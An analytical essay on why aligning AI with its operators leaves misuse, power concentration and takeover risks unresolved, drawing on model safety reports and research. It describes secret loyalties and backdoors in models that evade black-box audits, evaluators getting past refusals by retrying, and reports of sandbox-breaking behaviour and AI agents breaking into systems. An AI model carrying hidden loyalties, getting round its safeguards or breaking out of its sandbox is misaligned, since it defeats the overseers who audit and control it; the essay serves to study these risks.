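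A better objection is that people don't need economic power to live well. One commenter on Jones's essay asked why the world should have anything like a traditional economy after human-level AI. Another argued that an AI aligned with human values would use the world's resources for everyone's benefit. Children and pensioners already live decently without producing anything. But they rely on families, votes and laws, and those protections work because other people have the power to uphold them. So the objection turns an economic problem into a political one. After Jones explained that he meant alignment with an AI's creators, the second commenter agreed that the economic problem becomes one of making sure that whoever wins the race acts in humanity's interests.

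Competition between obedient AIs could also turn violent. Herd imagines progress gradual enough that the first group with human-level AI can't easily stop others from building their own. In this scenario, obedient systems that can improve themselves spread until some owner orders one to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd thinks whoever strikes first would probably win, which gives every owner a reason to attack early.

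Some commenters objected that if striking first wins, the first group to have such an AI could presumably have stopped the others, and if it couldn't, a first strike looks less attractive. One reply was that a strike can succeed and still be very bloody. Others doubted that attackers have so large an advantage outside biotechnology, or noted that every leader would have superhuman advice against starting a disastrous war. Herd concluded that a handful of governments with superintelligence might coexist for a while, though probably not indefinitely, and hoped that leaders would agree to a moratorium once they saw the danger up close. This is all speculative, but a reader can reject Herd's odds and still accept that obedient AI doesn't stop the people giving the orders from fighting each other.

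### BlueDot's five milestones

BlueDot's guide to building plans includes the same problems in a path with five milestones. It uses the term "transformative AI", which roughly means AI capable enough to fundamentally change the economy and society.

1. Technical controllability: it becomes possible to control or align transformative AI.
2. Deployment coordination: developers deploy only systems that are controlled or aligned.
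3. Power distribution: the people who deploy these systems don't use them to dominate everyone else.
4. Economic transition: most people keep meaningful power as AI automates their work.
5. Abundance and purpose: people live in plenty, and use AI on remaining challenges such as poverty, ageing and finding meaning.

Intent alignment achieves only the first of these. Jones's essay covers the next three. The fifth describes a flourishing world, and someone who wants a plan to deliver only lasting security could drop it.

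BlueDot chose where to divide the path, so the four remaining milestones aren't necessarily four fifths of the work. The technical milestone could be harder than all the others together. The order is also loose. BlueDot notes that a struggle over power might start while developers are still trying to coordinate, or might grow out of economic disruption. Bioterrorism and international conflict stay dangerous throughout, so BlueDot treats them as background risks.

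BlueDot still found the milestones more useful than its long lists of risks, partly because different groups could take charge of different milestones. The milestones also helped it find actions that serve several of them at once, such as building relationships with politicians and slowing deployment to gain time. But the milestones are conditions for the world to reach, so they would not meet BlueDot's own test for action until somebody assigned the work.

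The list omits the treatment of AI systems themselves. Carlsmith thinks that AI systems may well be moral patients, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake. If they are, using techniques that make them obey could amount to controlling an enormous workforce with no pay, no rights and no way to leave. Solving alignment would then make it easier to mistreat AI systems, even in a world where every human did well. Carlsmith worries that his own work on alignment will contribute to this.

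### Leaving the rest to aligned AI

Some people accept that these problems would remain and propose having aligned AI solve them. Carlsmith cares most about what he calls "transition benefits", which include superintelligent help with governing AI, dealing with reckless developers and making the next generation of systems safe. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he also describes "AI for AI safety" and automated alignment research as central to solving the alignment problem itself. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a similar scenario, in which developers build AI agents that are as trustworthy and competent as the best people alive and direct them to the remaining alignment challenges.

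Bowman's *The Checklist*, published in September 2024, is an early and detailed version with three chapters. In the first, Anthropic prepares. In the second, AI systems of roughly human ability "do our homework", which mostly means working out how to align much stronger systems. The third covers the period after that, and Bowman gives Anthropic no tasks in it. He hoped that governments and other institutions would be making the big decisions by then. If any were still up to Anthropic, he wanted it to help hand them to institutions wise and democratic enough to make them well, including some that don't exist yet.

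Bowman didn't claim that solving alignment would be enough, but he left the other problems to institutions that he didn't describe, at the time when he expected the stakes to be highest. Even solving alignment looked doubtful a year later, when researchers wrote on Anthropic's alignment blog in 2025 that they were unlikely to understand it well enough in time, and even less likely to know that they had succeeded. People who can't tell whether an AI is aligned have little reason to trust its advice on how to distribute power.

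Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented that the plan in Bowman's post needed a clear end point and an argument that it was acceptable. As he read it, the plan was to solve alignment more or less perfectly and then hand things over to the government. He worried that the default next step would be to build wildly superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

Greenblatt would rather build systems about as capable as top human experts and make them trustworthy enough to defer to on questions that people can't check. He would then have everyone wait, perhaps five years or more, before building anything much stronger. He would use a lot of AI labour to make that delay possible, for example by improving ways to monitor data centres and verify agreements. He and Bowman both expect AI to do much of the remaining work, but Greenblatt puts far more weight on giving the AI enough time to do it.

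Bowman himself thought that substantially superhuman systems might arrive within months or a few years of human-level ones, which would leave little time. Jones similarly warns that AI may not be good enough to solve these problems until it is highly capable, and by then the problems will have arrived. This slightly overstates the difficulty, because AI might become very good at research some time before it transforms armies and labour markets. But developers and governments largely decide how long such a period lasts, so a plan has to give them a reason to extend it.

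The people in charge also have to want the problems solved. Aligned AI could help a great deal with problems that persist because nobody knows the answer, such as how to check that a foreign data centre isn't training a forbidden model. But other problems persist because powerful people benefit from them. If a president intends to stay in office after his term ends, the problem is what he wants, not a lack of ideas for constitutional reform, and an obedient AI would help him stay.

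### Whether the rest can wait

Someone could accept all of this and still reasonably argue that loss of control is most of the risk, so people should solve alignment first and worry about the rest later. A rogue superintelligence might kill everyone, and nobody could recover from that.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that people lose control of AI, a 10% chance that someone uses AI to seize power, and a 5% chance of catastrophic misuse. These numbers are invented. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 68.4%. The table compares this with some alternatives, generously assuming that solving alignment eliminates the risk of losing control.

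| Situation | Loss of control | Seizure of power | Misuse | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing solved | 20% | 10% | 5% | 68.4% |
| Alignment solved, other risks unchanged | 0% | 10% | 5% | 85.5% |
| Alignment solved, seizure of power twice as likely | 0% | 20% | 5% | 76% |
| Alignment unsolved, other risks removed | 20% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

If solving alignment leaves the other two risks unchanged, it does more good than removing both of those risks. But obedient AI could make it easier to seize power, since a would-be dictator would not have to worry about his AI turning on him. If this doubles the chance of a seizure, solving alignment adds only 7.6 percentage points instead of 17.1, and removing the other two risks does more good. Solving alignment would still help unless the chance of a seizure rose to 28% or more.

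Preventing a seizure of power also does more good once alignment is solved. Halving the 10% risk of a seizure while alignment is unsolved raises the chance of a good outcome from 68.4% to 72.2%, a gain of 3.8 points. Halving the 20% risk once AI is obedient raises it from 76% to 85.5%, a gain of 9.5 points. So people who are more confident that researchers will solve alignment should care more about who will control the AI.

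The risks probably aren't independent, since a reckless race could make all of them more likely. But the argument for waiting still fails. If solving alignment left the other two risks at 10% and 5%, the chance of at least one happening would be between 10% and 15%, depending on how much they overlapped.

Timing matters more than the exact numbers. Laws and treaties take years to write, and they are easier to agree on while nobody has an overwhelming advantage. When a commenter told Jones that the world could not make a selfish winner share its AI, he agreed and said this was why people should act before anyone wins. The field could still reasonably put most of its technical researchers on alignment, as long as other people start on the remaining problems now.

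### Whether alignment is necessary

As Cappelen and colleagues note, people don't need to solve alignment if nobody ever builds superintelligence. Carlsmith adds that people might still get many of the benefits of superintelligence from narrower AI or from enhanced human minds. He also says people could "handle" the problem without solving it, by building superintelligent agents that they can use safely only for certain tasks, such as mathematical research, or under very tight restrictions. A plan based on either approach could do without a full solution, but people would have to keep from building superintelligence, or keep limiting how they use it, for as long as the danger lasted.

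If developers build superintelligent agents and put them to general use, alignment is very probably necessary, because even the best laws and institutions would do little against a rogue superintelligence. Their safety plan would still have to specify who may give the agents orders, what those people may not order, and how everyone else keeps a say.

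## Whether a plan must cover misuse

Even if researchers solve alignment, a plan needs several kinds of work to cover misuse. Developers have to limit what their models will help with and keep thieves from copying the weights (the trained parameters), because anyone with a copy can remove those limits. People outside the AI industry have to maintain barriers too. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Someone also has to detect attacks early and respond to them. A plan written inside an AI company can easily leave out everything beyond models and weights, since the company controls little else.

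### A path to harm, stage by stage

BlueDot broke scenarios into steps, including a bioterrorist attack that starts with a radicalised person getting access to a capable model and ends with a disease spreading. The table outlines a similar chain, with possible barriers at every stage.

| Stage | Possible barriers | Who maintains them |
|---|---|---|
| Someone forms the intent and finds money | Ways to report concerns, monitoring of extremist finance | Police, intelligence services, banks |
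| They get help from a capable model | Refusals, monitoring, vetted access, secure weights | AI developers |
| They look for materials and equipment | DNA order screening, licensing, flags on suspicious purchases | Suppliers, regulators |
| They try to make and use a weapon | Laboratory oversight, investigation | Laboratories, police |
| The harm spreads | Outbreak monitoring, vaccines, protective equipment | Public health agencies |

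An attacker has to get past every barrier, so several mediocre barriers can together give good protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five stops 60% of the serious attempts that reach it. About 1% of attempts then succeed, and 20 attempts over the life of the plan would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one success. Without the developers' barrier, that chance is about 40%. If AI also helps attackers at the other stages, so that each of the four remaining barriers stops only half of the attempts that reach it, the chance rises above 70%.

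There is some evidence that AI can weaken barriers outside the industry. The system card for Claude Mythos 5, a safety report released with the model in June 2026, describes a test of whether models can design DNA that evades order screening. For two of ten target pathogens, Mythos 5 produced workable designs that got past at least one screening method. Anthropic's threshold for even "low concern" is success on all ten, and it isn't confident that scores on this test predict real-world success. Still, a planner shouldn't treat screening as fully independent of what models can do.

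### Limits on closed models

Anthropic offers one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable is open to everyone and comes with classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos has fewer restrictions, and organisations working on cybersecurity or biology have to apply for it. Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across topics, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). That is encouraging, but attackers have far more than 1,000 hours, and an attacker might need to defeat the safeguards on only one topic.

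Blocking also hinders legitimate users, which pressures companies to block less. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than its predecessor, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. That may be true, since better classifiers can block fewer requests without missing more misuse, but a plan that relies on this claim should have someone outside the company check it.

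Classifiers don't stop someone who has stolen the weights. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards. In June, the company didn't think such states were prioritising this, but that is a judgement about their intentions and could quickly go out of date.

### How much AI helps an attacker

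The best evidence on amateurs comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models of mid-2025 along with the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

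Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of roughly 40% and 19%, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, though both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

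The trial provides little evidence about the rest of the chain, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case, since models and users both improve. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

AI helps much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The two results are consistent if AI has made up for much of novices' lack of knowledge but much less of their lack of practical skill. That lack of skill was probably still a real barrier in 2025, but a plan shouldn't rely on it for long.

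Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, but said this is hard to establish with full confidence. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

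The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a defensive exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, designed protection for crops against an imaginary disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. Graders thought the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. But in a separate trial on catastrophic biological scenarios, none of five teams produced a plan without critical gaps. Both samples are tiny, and Anthropic couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work.

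Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty. In an outside review, MCNAIR noted that the newest automated test for CB-2 it knew of dated from May. Any plan that requires action only after a model crosses a threshold is weaker if its tests become outdated as models improve.

In cybersecurity, testers can let a model attempt a whole attack on a simulated network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs one such simulation with 32 steps and about 20 machines, which it estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. It also gives models 70 shorter tasks at four levels of difficulty. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since testing began in 2023. The simulated networks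 have no active defenders, so a model that does well on them might still fail against a well-defended company.

### The open-weight lag

The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban users, improve the classifiers and withdraw the model. Once someone publishes a model's weights, the developer permanently loses these options, and trained refusals are a weak substitute. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some test tasks, AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

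Safeguards on closed models protect the public only until an open-weight model can do the same things. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January on an index of general ability. On cyber ability, AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, agreed that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was still well behind the strongest closed American models. By October, an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

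These figures don't show a steady trend, and none measures ability in biology. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. But if a lag of four to seven months applied to Mythos 5, released in June 2026, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. Controls on large data centres might not stop people from running such models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with frontier performance within a year.

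### What has to be ready before open models catch up

The lag is useful only if defenders use it. Anthropic gave some of them early access through Project Glasswing, which grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in June. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that 200 organisations barely make a difference to the industry as a whole. A plan would need to specify how small hospitals and water companies, which may have no security team, would benefit.

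Besides finding flaws, software makers have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it on people's computers, because attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

In biology, DNA suppliers in every country would need to screen orders, because an attacker can look for one that doesn't. Health agencies would need to be able to spot unusual outbreaks and have protective equipment in stock. Governments would also have to decide which tests an open-weight model must pass before release, although such restrictions can concentrate power in the companies that keep their weights private. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk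 but reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Most of this work takes longer than open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. If a screening law takes two years to pass and enforce, and open-weight models are six months behind, lawmakers have to start about 18 months before the dangerous closed model exists. The plan therefore has to call for the slow work to start based on a forecast, before any developer announces that its model has crossed a threshold, even though some of that work may turn out to be unnecessary.

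### Whether a plan about extinction can leave misuse out

A plan must cover misuse to pass BlueDot's test, because a world that has just lost a hundred million people to an engineered disease is not in a good state. A planner who cares only about extinction might still leave misuse out, because killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people. Some people live in remote places, and governments respond once an attack is under way. Most attacks would therefore probably not cause extinction, which is a fair reason to spend more on preventing loss of control.

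Even a planner who wants only survival has to consider what an attack would do to the rest of the plan. Suppose the plan depends on a treaty that has a 60% chance of holding. There is a 20% chance of a major attack while the treaty is in force, and an attack would cut the treaty's chance to 30%, because governments would blame each other and rush to build AI for defence. The overall chance falls to 54%, although the attack itself had no chance of causing extinction. (These numbers are all invented.)

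An attack could also make the treaty more likely. BlueDot lists warning shots that spur governments to act among the reasons AI might go well. If an attack raised the treaty's chance to 70%, the overall figure would be 62%. Nobody knows which reaction is more likely. It may depend on whether governments have a sensible response prepared or have to invent one in a panic, and a plan that leaves out misuse contains no such response.

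Plans that buy time have more reason to cover misuse. If the chance of a major attack is 4% each year, the chance of at least one is about 18% over five years and 56% over twenty. A halt on more powerful AI also gives open-weight developers time to catch up to the most powerful AI the treaty still allows. The negotiators would have to set the limit at a level that is safe in anyone's hands or restrict the release of weights below it.

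### Whether defence will catch up

Misuse might also be a temporary problem. BlueDot suggests that very rapid AI progress could reduce misuse by shortening the period between AI becoming dangerous in the wrong hands and AI being able to patch all the vulnerabilities. On this view, a plan needs to get through a few dangerous years, and speeding up AI progress may be the best way to do that. But BlueDot also notes that faster progress leaves less time to prevent loss of control.

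The evidence from software is mixed. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox's maker, Mozilla, told Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's vulnerability discovery figures, so defenders hadn't run out of bugs to find. In an article by The Next Web, Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems when OpenAI's agents broke into them. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls Delangue's claim overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

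Protecting people from a new disease is harder than patching software. AI may well speed up vaccine design, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine while the disease spreads. A planner could reasonably let restrictions on cyber requests lapse once important software gets fixed faster than attackers can exploit its flaws. Restrictions on biology requests would have to last until countries can contain a new disease about as quickly as someone could release one. A plan that describes the danger as temporary should include who is working on that capability and how long they expect it to take.

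## Whether a plan must cover authoritarian concentration of power

The police, intelligence services and AI companies that guard against misuse could also use AI to take power. Limits on what the public can ask a model to do won't stop them, because they set the limits. A plan therefore needs separate measures against authoritarian concentration of power, and the right ones depend on who is gaining power.

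### Insiders, regimes and dominant states

Insiders in a company or government might seize control of a country, for example if a president ordered an automated army to surround parliament. An existing regime might use AI to make itself impossible to remove. Or one state might become so much stronger than the others that it can dictate to them, perhaps while remaining a democracy at home.

These routes can combine. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, so even a coup in the most powerful country would leave much of the world outside the plotters' control. If that country then used AI to dominate the others, very little would remain outside their control. The profile also describes quieter ways to gain power. A company that provides most of a government's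 tax revenue may not need a coup to get its way. If everyone's AI adviser is slightly biased towards the company that made it, few people may notice.

None of this is automatically a catastrophe. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone who claims otherwise must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. That demand is fair, because almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, and many dictatorships have fallen. The case for treating AI differently depends on what made those dictatorships fall.

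### Why rulers have needed other people

A ruler needs soldiers to obey, officials to carry out decisions and workers to produce the wealth that the government taxes. Any of them can refuse, leak the plans or go on strike. Large projects also need many people. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. The leaders of such projects have to persuade these workers that the project is at least acceptable.

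Suppose, using invented numbers, that a coup needs ten commanders and each is 70% likely to go along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is under 3%. If obedient AI replaces eight of them, the chance rises to 49%, and if it replaces all ten, the plotters need nobody's agreement. Real commanders watch what the others do, and a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest of the army to stay out, so 3% is probably too low for many countries. Still, coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and AI could make them more likely.

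Soldiers and officials can refuse a leader's orders, but this check could disappear without anyone planning a coup. A defence ministry might replace its drone pilots with AI because it reacts faster, and a tax office might replace its inspectors because AI costs less. Each decision could be sensible on its own. But if a leader refused to leave office years later, there would be hardly anyone left in the army or civil service to object.

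It would then be very hard to remove him. Strikers would have no valuable labour to withhold, and protesters would face forces that feel no sympathy for them. Even his death might not end the regime, since AI systems could go on carrying out his wishes. If his country dominated the world, no foreign rival could bring him down. Such a regime would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, so a plan that aims for lasting security has to prevent it.

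*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, because the technology crosses borders easily, a regime can't frighten an AI system into compliance as it can a person, and automation would leave many citizens redundant and angry. But a regime doesn't need to frighten an AI system that reliably follows orders, so the second reason gets weaker as alignment improves. Angry citizens could bring the regime down if AI took their jobs before it replaced the police and army, but nobody can count on automation happening in that order.

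### Hidden loyalties, exclusive access and a runaway lead

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. A leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, but people could see this and object. The other two ways, secret loyalties in AI systems and exclusive access to the most capable ones, are harder to spot.

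An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to work normally but covertly serves a particular person or group. If such a system helps build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and one of them could eventually run military equipment.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf across many situations, though they may gain these soon. Backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger, are already feasible. Developers can defend against both by securing their infrastructure, checking training data, auditing finished models and monitoring them in use. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four defences significantly underdeveloped and doubt that the market alone will fix this. In a test on fairly small models, reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges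 Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), questioning a model from outside mostly missed a planted loyalty, but checking the training data revealed it. The hardest case is a chief executive who plants the loyalty himself, because he may also be able to call off the checks.

Without planting anything, people with exclusive access to the best models could use them to plan, persuade and hack while legislators, judges and journalists had only weaker ones. Companies already keep some models from the public, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos, often for good reasons.

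The gap in access could widen quickly if one project automates AI research, because better AI would speed up the research that produces still better AI. If the leading project starts working at twelve times the normal speed and its nearest rival gets there six months later, the leader will by then have made six years' worth of progress at the old pace. These numbers are only an illustration, and 80,000 Hours notes that the feedback might be weak. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* treats it as plausible that, as soon as early 2027, the company's AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. It includes these fields because fast progress in them could upset the global balance of power. Companies can be wrong about their own products, but a planner should take this warning seriously.

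A state with such a lead might dominate the others without a war. No country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income. If a country that started with a quarter grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would have half of the world's income after about five years and 99% after about 25. It would have to keep its monopoly on advanced AI for most of that time. That looks difficult because open-weight models have recently been only months behind the best closed ones, but automated research could make that lag much longer.

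### What a plan would need to include

The table lists five measures that a plan would need in order to cover concentration of power.

| Measure | What it should prevent | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Shared access to the best models | A few people having abilities nobody else can match | Developers, legislatures, allied governments |
| Publication of the values trained into models | A developer quietly making its models favour its owners | Developers |
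| Audits for hidden loyalties | A model that seems neutral but serves one person | Developers, outside auditors |
| Rules for government and military use | Leaders using AI forces outside the law | Legislatures, courts, defence ministries |
| Checks on the body that enforces the plan | The enforcer taking power itself | The governments that create it |

Companies have mostly offered principles on shared access. In April 2026 OpenAI published a statement opposing the concentration of power in a few companies, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization* reports that the company also pledged to spread the technology widely. To turn these principles into actions, a plan would have to specify who gets access and when. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when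 that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and outside auditors. It also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States.

Companies have done more to publish the values they train into models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic trains Claude to have. It lists the rule of law, political freedom and freedom from undue surveillance among the things Claude should weigh. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to pursue hidden agendas or favour the company's interests when helping users. Claude should also refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

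The constitution doesn't fully apply to some models built for specialised uses. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that this exception includes the models Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense. If so, the promise doesn't fully apply in the military, where people attempting a coup would most need AI's help. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) argues that calling the document a constitution risks obscuring who has power over the model and who is accountable for it.

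Publication still helps outsiders notice a change, but they may notice it late. Anthropic promises to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version, so for up to three months a powerful model could be following rules that nobody outside the company has read. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes "red-line principles" for all deployments of its models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that one of them is a promise never to give ChatGPT background instructions that intentionally compromise its objectivity. If OpenAI keeps this promise, it would prevent such instructions from biasing ChatGPT's advice, but it would not prevent bias that comes from training.

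Anthropic has also begun work that could help catch secret loyalties. It aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for manipulation by insiders and attackers. It has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. This could reveal whether someone swapped or altered a model after training, but it would not detect a loyalty trained into the approved weights.

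Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes checking a sample of training data against the constitution. In October 2026 the company reported that the check had found nothing beyond what existing reviews caught, and that it was no longer run routinely. Dropping the routine check is a reasonable way to save effort if the aim is to find accidents, but it is less reassuring as protection against a senior insider who knows how the existing reviews work. Outside auditors would help, and Anthropic planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support independent evaluators embedded in AI companies.

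Rules for government use also come largely from companies. OpenAI's *Principles for national security partnerships* rule out support for mass domestic surveillance and commit the company to uses that avoid concentrating power. But a government that dislikes these terms could turn to another supplier or an open-weight model. Legislators would have to require that military AI refuse unlawful orders and that several officials approve any domestic use. A defence ministry could also buy from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's models wouldn't affect the whole army.

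None of these steps restrains whoever enforces the plan. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council. The leading company gets three of its nine seats and supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking a merger that the company wants, the council's models predict economic collapse, and the proposal fails. The company has gained this influence without a coup. A plan that creates a powerful inspectorate would have to specify who appoints and dismisses its leaders, whose AI it relies on and when its powers expire.

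Most of these measures restrain people who already live under the rule of law. They would do little about a regime that controls its own courts and trains its own models. Against such a regime, a plan has to rely on other countries, which could restrict sales of chips and surveillance tools, negotiate limits on military AI, or try to stay ahead of the regime in AI.

### Whether bad human rule beats AI rule

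Someone could think a permanent dictator would be terrible but still consider a rogue superintelligence both worse and more likely. A human ruler probably wants at least some other people to survive. 80,000 Hours considers further reasons for hope. AI might make everyone rich even if they have no vote, and a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to jail critics. But people who are willing to seize power tend to have other bad traits, and a ruler who depends on nobody can abandon his good intentions without consequence. The Khmer Rouge, a small group with unchecked power, murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

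Even a reader who strongly prefers human rule to AI rule should usually want to prevent coups, because a world without a coup might also avoid an AI takeover. Suppose this reader gives a world with neither 100 points, a human dictatorship 40 and an AI takeover 0. The reader should then prefer a coup only if an AI takeover would otherwise be more than 60% likely.

In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that a successful coup would be evidence that alignment works, because the AI would have been able to take over a country and still handed power back to the person who gave the order. If so, preventing the coup would more likely have led to no takeover than to a takeover by a rogue AI. The commenter also expected an attempted coup to make it much easier for a misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily keep it under human control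 at the same time. These arguments are speculative, but they give even people who worry only about rogue AI a reason to prevent coups.

AI takeover may still be more likely than people using AI to concentrate power, and 80,000 Hours ranks takeover as the top problem. But only a few dozen people are working on AI-enabled concentration of power, and some of their work also helps to prevent takeover. For example, an audit for hidden goals can help whether a person planted the goals or they arose by accident.

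### Whether democracies should race to stay ahead

Many people think the best protection against authoritarian rule is for democracies to build the most powerful AI first. Anthropic wants a policy roadmap that makes the whole industry safe without slowing democracies' AI development relative to that of autocracies. OpenAI argues that AI can help democracies defend their populations and institutions. Concern about autocracies leading is reasonable, because an autocracy with a decisive lead could secure its rule at home and then dominate everyone else, with no outside power left to resist it.

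But the plan also has to keep the winning country democratic. A lead large enough to deter a foreign dictator also gives someone at home AI that no court or opposition party can match. Fear of losing the race is a good excuse for secrecy, hasty military deployment and a single national project, all of which make it easier for insiders to take power. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that authoritarian practices such as expanding surveillance aren't confined to autocracies. Amodei himself finds it deeply unclear whether our political systems are mature enough to wield the power that AI will bring.

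If the United States dominated the world, people in Brazil or Indonesia would have no vote on the decisions that mattered most to them, even if the United States stayed a perfect democracy.

The argument for racing is strongest if the rival will keep going regardless of what democracies do. If the rival would accept limits that both sides could verify, racing gives up a safer option. Even a planner who expects no agreement can try both to keep democracies ahead, for example by preventing the theft of model weights, and to impose binding limits on the leading government and its companies before they win.

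### Whether this makes the plan political

BlueDot Impact hoped to keep its plan from becoming a political agenda, but covering concentration of power makes that difficult. Nearly everyone opposes a bioweapon attack, while a proposal about who should control AI threatens particular people. 80,000 Hours warns that publicity could provoke those who stand to gain from concentrated power, or give them the idea of seizing it. It could even lead people to seize power because they expect others to.

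A plan that never mentions concentration of power can still affect who holds it. A plan in which one national project builds superintelligence gives enormous power to whoever runs that government. A licensing system gives power to the officials who grant the licences.

A planner can still avoid some of the politics. Every party has a reason to want a rule that no single official can command the army's AI, because it expects to be in opposition one day. How much to tax AI companies is a much more partisan question, which a plan could leave to voters. But neutral rules might not be enough, since a company could become rich enough to control a government without breaking any of them. The choice of wording and work also matters. 80,000 Hours prefers "power concentration" to "power grabs", and it recommends transparency and audits because a would-be dictator would find them harder to misuse than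 a detailed account of how to take over.

### Whether a ban on superintelligence would be enough

Some people think the best protection is a ban on building superintelligence, which is missing from the lists of measures, including the one by 80,000 Hours. If nobody builds superintelligence, nobody can use it to outgrow or overpower the rest of the world. A ban would also stop a runaway lead if it took effect before AI could automate AI research.

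However, weaker AI may be enough to concentrate power. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies*, AI already makes mass surveillance far cheaper and less labour-intensive. A force of obedient drones wouldn't need superhuman intelligence to do the work of a few battalions. To prevent a coup using such drones, a ban might have to cover AI of roughly human ability and start soon.

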